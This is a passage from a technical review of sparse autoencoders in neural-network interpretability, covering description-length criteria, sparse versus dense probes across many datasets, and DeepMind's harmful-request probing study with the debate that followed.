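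But any real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. With one latent for each of a billion vectors, the same formula gives 37 bits, so the memorising SAE needs fewer bits than the published one. To rule it out, we have to include the dictionary in the description length or test the SAE on new data, where stored copies would give poor reconstructions.

### An experiment on handwritten digits

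Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various widths and levels of sparsity, and compared those with a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. They then calculated the description length from how often each latent took each value.

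Narrow SAEs with many active latents had long descriptions because each description included many values. Their latents looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with few active latents also had long descriptions because identifying each active latent took more bits. Their latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

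This result is promising, since nothing in the criterion refers to strokes, but it is a small one. The SAEs described images rather than the activations of a language model, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by looking at a sample of them. The size of the dictionary also matters more here, because its bits are spread over only 60,000 MNIST training images. At 5 bits per number, a thousand latents of 784 pixels each would add 65 bits per image, so including the dictionary in the description length would favour somewhat narrower SAEs.

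### When splitting saves bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also argue that description length discourages unhelpful feature splitting. Suppose that concepts A and B sometimes occur together. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second dictionary is always sparser, as in the example of coloured shapes. But the message must also tell the friend which latents are inactive. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on for a fraction p of inputs, the best code for it takes on average

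H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

In the table, A and B are each present 10% of the time.

| A and B occur together | Two latents: average active | Two latents: bits | Three latents: average active | Three latents: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (by chance) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Sparsity favours three latents in both rows, while description length favours them only when A and B usually occur together. The description-length rule is clear, but it depends on how often concepts occur together, which may have little to do with whether the extra latent helps a reader. The margin in the first row is also under 2%.

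The rule does not prevent absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on a special case. Suppose that 20% of inputs mention an animal and 10% mention a bird. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 1.19 bits, while latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" take 0.94, so counting bits favours the dictionary with no general latent for animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in a tree and sending "bird" only when "animal" is active. The tree takes 0.92 bits and keeps the general latent, but it requires a different kind of SAE.

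More recent evidence suggests that splitting may partly reverse as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of concepts, which occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that any dictionary smaller than this set that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many latents on some inputs. They illustrate this with a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have saved nothing.

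Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features found by SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. In hierarchies such as biological species, the two largest sizes were best at recovering both general and specific concepts, and some general latents that had disappeared at intermediate sizes came back. If this also holds for the activations of language models, counting the dictionary in the description length could lead researchers to stop at a size where general latents are missing.

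### Short codes and readable codes

Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that a short code need not be readable. A decoder that combined latents in complicated ways might compress activations further, but the meaning of each latent would then depend on the others, and 25,000 latents form 312 million pairs. They therefore require independent additivity, meaning that a reader can understand each latent separately and combine the results. Ordinary SAEs meet this requirement in the sense that each active latent adds its own direction to the reconstruction, although a single latent can still mix several concepts.

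Mixing concepts can shorten the code. With the smaller SAE in the example above, replacing two active latents with one saves about 23 bits every time the two concepts occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that restricting how much latents may mix concepts can never reduce the number of active latents needed for a given accuracy. It also shows, in a simplified model, that the restriction sometimes increases that number.

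Mencattini and colleagues then compared published SAEs for Gemma on nine measures of quality. They reasoned that allowing an SAE to use more latents or make larger errors should let its latents become purer, so a good measure of readability should improve. For one family of SAEs, the score based on automated descriptions got worse in 89% of the pairs they could compare, so they concluded that this score is unreliable.

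At face value, however, the same result favours short codes, because the SAEs with fewer active latents and no more error usually had more readable latents. But dictionary size could also explain the pattern. A larger dictionary can reduce both the error and the number of active latents, and counting only active latents ignores the dictionary's size. The theorem also concerns the best possible SAE at each level of sparsity and error, which a trained SAE may not be. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether shorter codes are easier to read.

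### Precision and equal error

The choice of precision can change which SAE has the shortest description. Leaving out the bits for the dictionary, an SAE with 1,024 latents and 100 active takes 1,800 bits at 8 bits per value, while one with about a million latents and 70 active takes 1,960. At 16 bits per value they take 2,600 and 2,520, so the order reverses. Ayonrinde and colleagues lower the precision until the error starts to exceed their tolerance, but someone still has to choose that tolerance. In the forum discussion, a reader asked whether one SAE might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected so if all values had the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

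SAEs with equal reconstruction error may also preserve different information. Suppose one coordinate of the activations encodes a text's language and another its sentiment, with equal variation in each. An SAE that loses the language coordinate has the same squared error as one that loses the sentiment coordinate, but a language probe would work only on the second SAE's reconstructions. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that rewards preserving the information linear probes can extract. In three paired runs, this reduced the distortion of probe predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%, with no increase in reconstruction error and about the same number of active latents. The dictionaries were also the same size, so the simple formula for description length would barely distinguish SAEs trained with the extra term from those trained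 without it.

### A full count for an image model

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Sharkey again worked on, gives a fuller count. It adds up the bits needed to name the active parts, send their values, correct the remaining error, and send the dictionary, dividing the dictionary's bits among the vectors. Each number in the dictionary gets ½ log₂ N bits for N vectors, which is about 10 bits for a million vectors and 15 for a billion.

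They used this count to compare ordinary SAEs with ones whose latents come in blocks that switch on together. Identifying the active latents takes fewer bits when they come in blocks. Choosing 16 out of 8,192 blocks of three takes about 164 bits, while choosing 48 out of 24,576 separate latents takes about 497. But a block also has more values to send, so very large blocks waste bits.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 SAEs on activations from DINOv3, an image model, and set the required accuracy by what the activations are used for. When they degraded the activations, image classification hardly got worse until about 20% of the variation was lost, while depth estimation got noticeably worse beyond about 10%. At the 20% level, one of their three block designs gave shorter descriptions than single latents at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and it did best with two to four dimensions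 per block. Another design did best with one to three. The differences near the optimum were small, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

The shorter description also changed what counted as one part. In InceptionV1, each ordinary latent responded to curves at a narrow range of angles, while a single block covered all the angles and represented each one as a position within the block. One block is arguably a better account of curve detection than many separate detectors, but a reader has to interpret a position in several dimensions instead of a single activation strength.

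### Activations are not the computation

Even a complete count of this kind measures only the length of a description of activations. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that description length might be a better target than sparsity, but that perhaps no such proxy is sufficient. They also point out that activations interact with a network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms themselves. In the car-detector example, a short code could record that the wheel, window and car neurons are active without recording that the car neuron adds the other two and subtracts 1. Two networks could have identical activations in one layer and use them differently in the next, and the same SAE would describe that layer equally well in both.

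Gauderis, Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore apply description length to the way a model is divided into components. They require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does. Other researchers have applied the idea directly to a network's weights.

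## Interpretable probes built from sparse features, tested on 113 datasets

Reconstruction error, sparsity and description length measure how an SAE encodes activations. Researchers can also judge an SAE by whether its latents improve a task that people already care about. Probing is a good candidate because ordinary dense probes work well and provide a clear baseline. If an SAE separates a network's concepts, a probe that uses only a few latents should be easier to interpret than a dense probe, and it might also be more accurate.

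### Building a probe from latents

We start with texts that someone has labelled 1 if they have the concept and 0 if they don't. We run the language model on each text and record one layer's activations, usually at the last token. The SAE's encoder turns these into a list of latent activations. For each latent i, we then measure how much its average differs between the two classes:

dᵢ = |average of latent i on texts labelled 1 − average on texts labelled 0|

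We keep the k latents with the largest differences and fit a linear probe only on those. Finally, we read the latents' descriptions to see what the probe relies on.

Suppose we want to detect text written by AI, and the SAE has three latents.

| Description of latent | Average on AI text | Average on human text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop at the end | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Formal linking words | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
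| Dogs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With k = 2, we drop the latent for dogs, and training might produce the probe p = σ(2f₁ + f₂ − 3), where f₁ and f₂ are the activations of the first two latents. A typical AI text, with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1.2, scores 0.90. Deleting its final full stop reduces f₁ to 0 and the score to 0.14. Anyone who reads the first latent's description can foresee this failure. A dense probe might depend on the full stop just as heavily, but nobody could tell by reading its thousands of weights.

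### What sparse probes should improve

Sparse probes are expected to make such accidental cues visible, need less labelled data and generalise better. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, has 3,584 weights, so it can easily fit 20 labelled texts through accidental patterns. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights, so it can fit fewer such patterns.

Counting only the weights overstates this advantage, because we also use the labels to choose the latents. With ten texts, five from each class, a latent that switched on and off at random like a coin toss would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. A dictionary of 131,072 such latents would therefore contain about 128 that matched perfectly by chance. Real latents are inactive most of the time, which makes such matches rarer, but a search through a large dictionary can still find some.

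SAEs might also ease some older problems with probes. Sharkey and colleagues point out that building a good dataset for even one concept can take a lot of work, and that a probe can find only concepts people have already defined precisely enough to label. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so the dictionary may contain a useful concept that nobody thought to look for, and researchers can reuse it for many tasks. They still need labels to choose the latents for each task.

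Probes detect correlation, so they can pick up a concept that the network never uses. Sparse probes help less with this problem, because a latent may also track such a concept. Sharkey and colleagues also list the open question of how to restrict probes so that they generalise well. Choosing a few latents is one possible answer.

### Anthropic's early results

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported some encouraging results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests in one area of biology, using either latents or the original activations as inputs. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

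On synthetic test data, the latents did about as well as the original activations or slightly better. The gap was larger on a test set translated into other languages and encodings, where the latents scored 0.96 and the original activations 0.90. On human data, however, the original activations did slightly better in the larger of the two models.

These results depended on several choices. The researchers used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, instead of its activation at the last token. They trained the SAEs on extra biology text. They also had to mark speakers in conversations the same way in the training data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier.

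The latents also exposed a fault in the training data. One latent that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in the harmless synthetic examples. The researchers confirmed that the classifier trained on the original activations had learned the same false cue. They also looked for cues by inspecting that classifier's largest weights, but the cues they found this way had much less effect.

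Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as the other classifiers, so the SAE had evidently missed a lot of relevant information. They suspected that the sparsity penalty had shrunk the latents' activations and so left traces of each latent in the reconstruction error, but they did not investigate this. They presented all these results as preliminary and said that the original activations may be better when accuracy matters most.

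### Testing 113 datasets

A single task can favour one method by chance, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Each dataset has a yes-or-no question. Some are simple, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement logically follows from another.

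Most of their tests used Gemma-2-9B and published SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. They built sparse probes with 16 latents for readability and 128 for accuracy. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the original activations: a linear probe, a linear probe on the activations' main directions of variation, a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples, an ensemble of decision trees, and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each of these five methods.

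In their main test, which they call the quiver of arrows, Kantamneni and colleagues measure whether someone who already has these methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they choose the method with the highest AUC on a validation set (data held back from training) and measure its AUC on separate test data. They then repeat the procedure with SAE probes among the options and take the change in test AUC as the benefit.

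Choosing the method before seeing the test results matters because the highest of several noisy scores is often high by luck. In a forum post about the study, its lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, say they at first made the mistake of picking the winner by its test score, and that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets only for this reason. When they used the validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance which method would do better.

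With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected no gain, since an SAE loses some information and a dense probe has enough data to learn from. They thought restricting the probe to meaningful latents would compensate for the lost information in harder conditions, so they tested four such conditions.

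| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over a dense linear probe |
| Distribution shift | New languages, altered names and harder examples in 8 datasets | Often worse than a dense linear probe |

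In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with a dense linear probe. With only a few training examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The result for scarce data is the most damaging to the proposal because the average did not improve even with this advantage. Results were similar on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, although the researchers did not retest distribution shift.

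The simplest probes were generally the least accurate. On almost every dataset, AUC rose as the probe used more latents, and SAEs with more active latents gave better probes. Dictionary size hardly mattered. On a smaller Gemma model, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka SAE. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

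### A latent that only worked in English

The test for the phrase "living room" shows that a latent can have a sensible description and still generalise badly. One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. Its description was accurate for English text but did not mention this limit.

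Sparse probes might also fail because some of their latents respond to irrelevant cues. To test this, the researchers asked a language model to rank the eight latents in a probe by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three datasets, far less than the probes had lost on the shifted data. In the French test, the latent ranked last, which was described as representing laboratory materials, had the highest AUC of the eight. Either its description was wrong or it responded to an accidental pattern in the test set.

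### Finding faults in datasets

The latents were more useful for checking the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent alone reached an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description mentioned statistical and numerical data, which was misleading because the latent activated mostly on full stops and other punctuation. After seeing these examples, the researchers checked the dataset and found that AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space.

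Another latent revealed wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". Three language models then classified 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the models may have been too strict.

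On sentences whose labels the models marked as wrong, the latent matched the models' classification more often than a probe with 128 latents, which did much better than a dense linear probe. The trained probes had probably learned some of the labelling errors. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

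Simple baselines could find both faults. The dense probe also picked out ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco". For the AI-text dataset, the researchers ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that its highest scores were on punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still found the latents much easier to use, because public websites already provide descriptions and examples for each one. They also doubt that the baseline would reveal a probe's second or third most important cue. They suggest testing SAEs by how many such faults people can find with them in a limited time.

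### Using the whole text

Most of these probes used only the last token, but Anthropic's best results came from max-pooling over the whole prompt. The choice can make a large difference, because a last-token probe can detect an insult near the start of a long comment only if the model has carried that information to the end. Max-pooling works well on latents because each is usually inactive, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. It works much less well on the original dimensions, because each mixes many concepts and any of them could have produced the maximum.

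Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their datasets. With only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the dense probe a better way to use the whole text:

score = Σₜ αₜ(xₜ · v),  where αₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t. Training sets the direction q, which determines how much each token counts, and the direction v, which determines what the probe measures there. When the SAE probes and the baseline could each use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from text that was unavailable to the baseline.

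### Positive and mixed results elsewhere

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used three Gemma 2 models on safety-related tasks, including detecting harmful prompts and toxic comments in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and all others to 0, and fitted a linear classifier to all the latents. They compared this with a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based on word counts.

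They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of positive cases found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On toxic comments, the full set of latents scored between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the last-token probe. The advantage persisted with only a fraction of the training data. Classifiers trained on English still worked on other languages, but their F1 was 15–20% lower than that of classifiers trained on the target language.

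This is evidence that SAE latents contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence for simple probes, because Gallifant and colleagues' classifier could use all 16,000 to 131,000 of an SAE's latents. When they kept only a few selected latents, F1 on toxic comments fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. In transfer between languages, however, a small selection did better on average and varied less, while the full set gave the best single results.

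In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They selected single latents using questions about short passages, then tested them on other material, such as equations with missing values and questions about the ages of people of varying fame. On the passage questions, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for dense probes.

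Neither approach was reliable on other kinds of question. Some latents matched the dense probe on one dataset, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. But the latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Heindrich and colleagues later found that the SAE contained good latents for several of the datasets, but the usual selection method had missed them. Combining latents helped on the original kind of question but not on new ones. Part of the difficulty is therefore finding the right latents, which someone with examples from only one setting may be unable to do.

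### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave their probes different information and compared them with different alternatives.

| Study | What the SAE classifier used | What it had to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Latents, best results with max-pooling | Linear classifier on original activations | Equal or better on synthetic data, not on human data |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | 16 or 128 latents at the last token | Best of five methods at the last token | No overall gain |
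| Kantamneni and colleagues, whole text | 128 latents with max-pooling or at the last token | Dense probes on the last token or whole text | Wins on 8.7% of datasets |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All latents, summed over the text | Linear probe at the last token, word counts | Usually better |
| Heindrich and colleagues | One latent at the last token | Linear probe at the last token | Worse on familiar questions, mixed on new ones |

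In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the positive and negative results can both be correct because the studies used different baselines. Latents summed over a whole text may beat a last-token probe, while a dense probe that also uses the whole text may close much of the gap. But they warn against attributing the entire disagreement to pooling, because Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooling. The studies also differ in their data, how they select latents and which classifiers they fit. Like Gallifant and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues tried converting pooled latents to zeros and ones. This gave worse results, but they used maxima instead of sums and 128 latents instead of the whole dictionary. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time.

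Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned dense probe when people already know what they want to detect. An SAE is more attractive when people want to discover concepts or ask many questions about the same model, because they can reuse its dictionary.

### Detectors for known concepts

Researchers cannot check whether latents match the concepts in a real language model, because nobody has a list of those concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Some concepts tend to occur together, and others can occur only with a more general concept, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

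They trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the concept whose direction was most similar, and counted that concept as present whenever the latent was active. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts. Allowing more latents to be active at once increased both the share of true cases the SAEs detected and the number of false positives.

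Every concept in these data is a direction by construction, as SAEs assume, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the gap on how SAEs are designed and trained. One cause is that the SAEs have fewer latents than there are concepts, which the researchers think is always true for language models. With too few latents, training favors latents that mix concepts, as it does when the code is too sparse. An SAE design that selects latents one at a time had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true concepts poorly.

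The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the linear probes learned from labels for each concept, while the latents had no labels and used a fixed threshold. A probe that combined several latents might do better than 0.88, but it would be readable only if single latents matched single concepts. The artificial data also leave out many complications of real networks, such as concepts that do not correspond to a single direction.

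Another reason SAE probes rarely win may be that dense probes already do so well when labels are plentiful. The score of 0.974 leaves little room for improvement, even with a perfect dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage.

Dense probes also have weaknesses under superposition, as the three colours in two dimensions show. Suppose we train a probe for red on only two mixtures: red with green, at (0.5, 0.87), and green with blue, at (−1, 0). A linear probe that separates these as widely as possible puts its boundary halfway between them. A new mixture of red with blue, at (0.5, −0.87), lies exactly on that boundary, so the probe gives red a probability of 0.5. But if we know the three colour directions, we can search for the fewest colours that produce the new mixture and find red and blue. *Stop Probing, Start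 Coding* (2026) shows a similar failure on new combinations of known concepts. In its toy example, even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed, while a separate search for the sparsest code of each input recovered every concept.

### Training SAEs to preserve what probes read

The extra loss term that Deshpande proposed in July 2026, meant to keep the information that linear probes can extract, compares probes before and after compression. For a batch of n activation lists, stacked as the rows of a grid X, and a list y of target values, the predictions of the best linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights are

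ŷ = K(X)y,  where K(X) = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. The damage to this probe is the squared difference between K(X)y and K(X̂)y, where X̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of X. Deshpande averaged this damage over random targets in the experiments on language models, so the method needed no labels.

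The new term changes the penalty for losing each direction in the activations. If s measures how strongly the activations vary along a direction, losing that direction adds s to the squared reconstruction error and, in a simplified setting, (s / (s + nλ))² to the damage to probes. With nλ = 1, losing a direction with s = 100 adds 100 to the reconstruction error and 0.98 to the probe damage, while losing one with s = 4 adds 4 and 0.64. The weaker direction therefore matters about two-thirds as much as the stronger one for probes, compared with 4% as much for reconstruction. Doubling the weight on targets that depend on the weaker direction raises its probe damage to 1.28, making it the more important one to keep. Researchers can use these weights to choose which information to prioritize. On artificial data, prioritizing a chosen family of targets reduced the damage to them by 25% compared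 with an ordinary SAE.

The improvement on GPT-2 averaged about 11%, with 67–69% of random targets clearly improving and 9–10% clearly getting worse. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction also made the model 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right name to continue a sentence than using an ordinary SAE's reconstruction did.

These gains are for probes that can use every dimension of the reconstruction. An SAE can preserve information for such probes while spreading it over many latents, which does not help someone who wants a short, readable probe. Deshpande limited probes to five latents in another small model, and their average AUC was about 0.004 lower with the new training method than with the ordinary one.

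## Google DeepMind's harmful-request probes and the dispute over short explanations

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how probes cope with new kinds of data on only eight of their 113 datasets. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported a study focused on this question. They measured how well sparse and dense probes detect harmful requests to a chatbot when the requests differ in kind from the training examples.

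### Why the team expected sparse probes to win

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data. The first is noise, meaning accidents of the particular examples, which a probe can easily avoid learning when it has enough data. The second is spurious correlations, which hold throughout data like the training set but fail elsewhere. The third, which Smith and colleagues call the true signal, holds everywhere. With plenty of data, a probe's performance on new kinds of request therefore depends on how much it relies on true signal rather than spurious correlations.

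The team assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would represent each concept with one latent or a small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents should then rely on the important concepts, while a dense probe could also use many weak spurious cues. If so, sparse probes might do no better than dense ones on data similar to their training data but should do better on unfamiliar data.

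### What they held out and what they found

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless requests from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wording meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse) to some harmful requests. To others they added an instruction that made the request innocent, such as asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that only detected dangerous words would misclassify these.

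The out-of-distribution data came from different datasets, including one of requests that sound toxic but are harmless. It also contained two kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of innocent instruction that were absent from training. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
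| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though sometimes close after extra SAE training |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the dense probe |

The team had predicted the opposite. Sparse probes with enough latents matched the dense probe on familiar requests but fell behind on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

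On new kinds of request, the dense probe misranks about one pair in a thousand, while a probe on the original SAE's reconstructions misranks about one in twenty. The latter can use every dimension of the reconstruction, so its errors cannot come from having too few latents. The SAE must have discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar requests but mattered for new ones.

The latents did help the team clean its data. In an early version, a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same cues and generalised less well. The team acknowledges this, but adds that simpler methods might have found the cues too.

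### How good the dense probe was

The dense probe's near-perfect AUC is limited evidence of its value as a safety monitor. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, while a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose that on new data every harmful request scores 0.4 and every harmless one scores 0.1. The AUC would be 1, but a monitor with its threshold at 0.5 would never raise an alarm.

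Other researchers have found that probes with fixed thresholds can fail badly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe on a Gemma 3 model was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but recognised none of the harmful requests in one new dataset and 1.2% of those in another. It concludes that such probes may be learning superficial patterns. Some of these failures could come from a threshold that does not suit the new data, since accuracy on a dataset of only harmful requests cannot show whether the probe scores them higher than harmless ones.

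*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Its probes kept about the same AUC when applied to later versions of the model they were trained on, but on an independent set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. DeepMind's comparison is still evidence against sparse probes, because all its probes used the same data, but its figure of 0.999 may not hold on other data.

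### The decision to give SAEs lower priority

Smith and colleagues considered several possible reasons for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Or it may represent spurious cues just as cleanly as the true signal, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the right ones. The researchers suspect a mixture of these.

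They also found a weakness in the usual readability scores, which give every latent in an SAE equal weight. A dictionary of 10,000 latents could have 9,900 readable ones, each active on one word in 10,000, and 100 unreadable ones, each active on half of all words. It would score as 99% readable, but about 50 of the 51 latents active on a typical word would be unreadable. The team recommends weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

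The team decided to give research on SAEs lower priority, citing its own result and others' negative results on probing models, steering them and removing knowledge from them. It still expected to use SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour, but it no longer thought that a little more work would make models easy to interpret, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

### Would a perfect decomposition have helped?

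Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones. The team's prediction also relied on the assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. Marks considered the arguments for this assumption fairly weak, and pointed out that it is not specifically about SAEs or even neural networks.

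A small example shows how sparse probes could do worse than denser ones even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose nine independent cues each identify harmful requests correctly 80% of the time, and each cue has its own flawless latent. A probe that takes a majority vote of all nine is right 98% of the time, and one that uses three is right 90% of the time. On new data, three of the nine cues become no better than chance. The nine-cue probe falls to 91%. A probe with three cues chosen at random falls to 79% on average, and to 50% if those are the three that failed.

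The result would reverse if one latent matched harmful intent itself and kept working on new data, because a probe on that latent alone would not depend on anything else. Whether simplicity helps depends on how the concept relates to its cues, and a good decomposition does not guarantee that this relation is simple. The question-mark latent, for example, may have represented question marks perfectly, but a probe on it alone would have been excellent only on the uncleaned data and poor elsewhere.

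Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar by having a language model remove the least relevant latents from their probes, but the gains were small. Marks and colleagues had earlier used people's understanding of latents to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without any data labelled for gender. Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well on the same task.

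Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that besides the probes, the decision had also rested on several failed applications and on known faults of SAEs, such as absorption. He defended the experiment as a practical test, arguing that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful for detecting harmful intent. In his view, the gap counts against SAEs whether the model has no concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to find it.

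This answers the practical question but does not refute Marks's point about the cause. The probes on reconstructions show that flaws in the SAEs hurt generalisation, but not that a perfect SAE would have given sparse probes an advantage.

Another reader in the discussion with Marks suggested that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, slightly different from the one used to label the data. An SAE that found the model's concept would be faithful but would still score worse than a dense probe fitted to the labels. The reader proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. Capturing the model's concept would be an advantage in that test.

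### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks where people name a concept in advance and then detect it, steer a model towards it or remove it. They argue that the positive results come from tasks where people don't know the concept in advance and have to discover it, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. As evidence of the negative results, they cite the study of 113 datasets and an evaluation with 500 concepts in which several simple methods, including linear probes and prompting a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE.

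One of their main examples is a study by some of the same researchers, who trained an SAE on representations of news headlines. They kept the latents that predicted how much engagement a headline received, and a language model described each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar method applied to data on which chatbot responses people prefer showed that people often preferred toxic responses.

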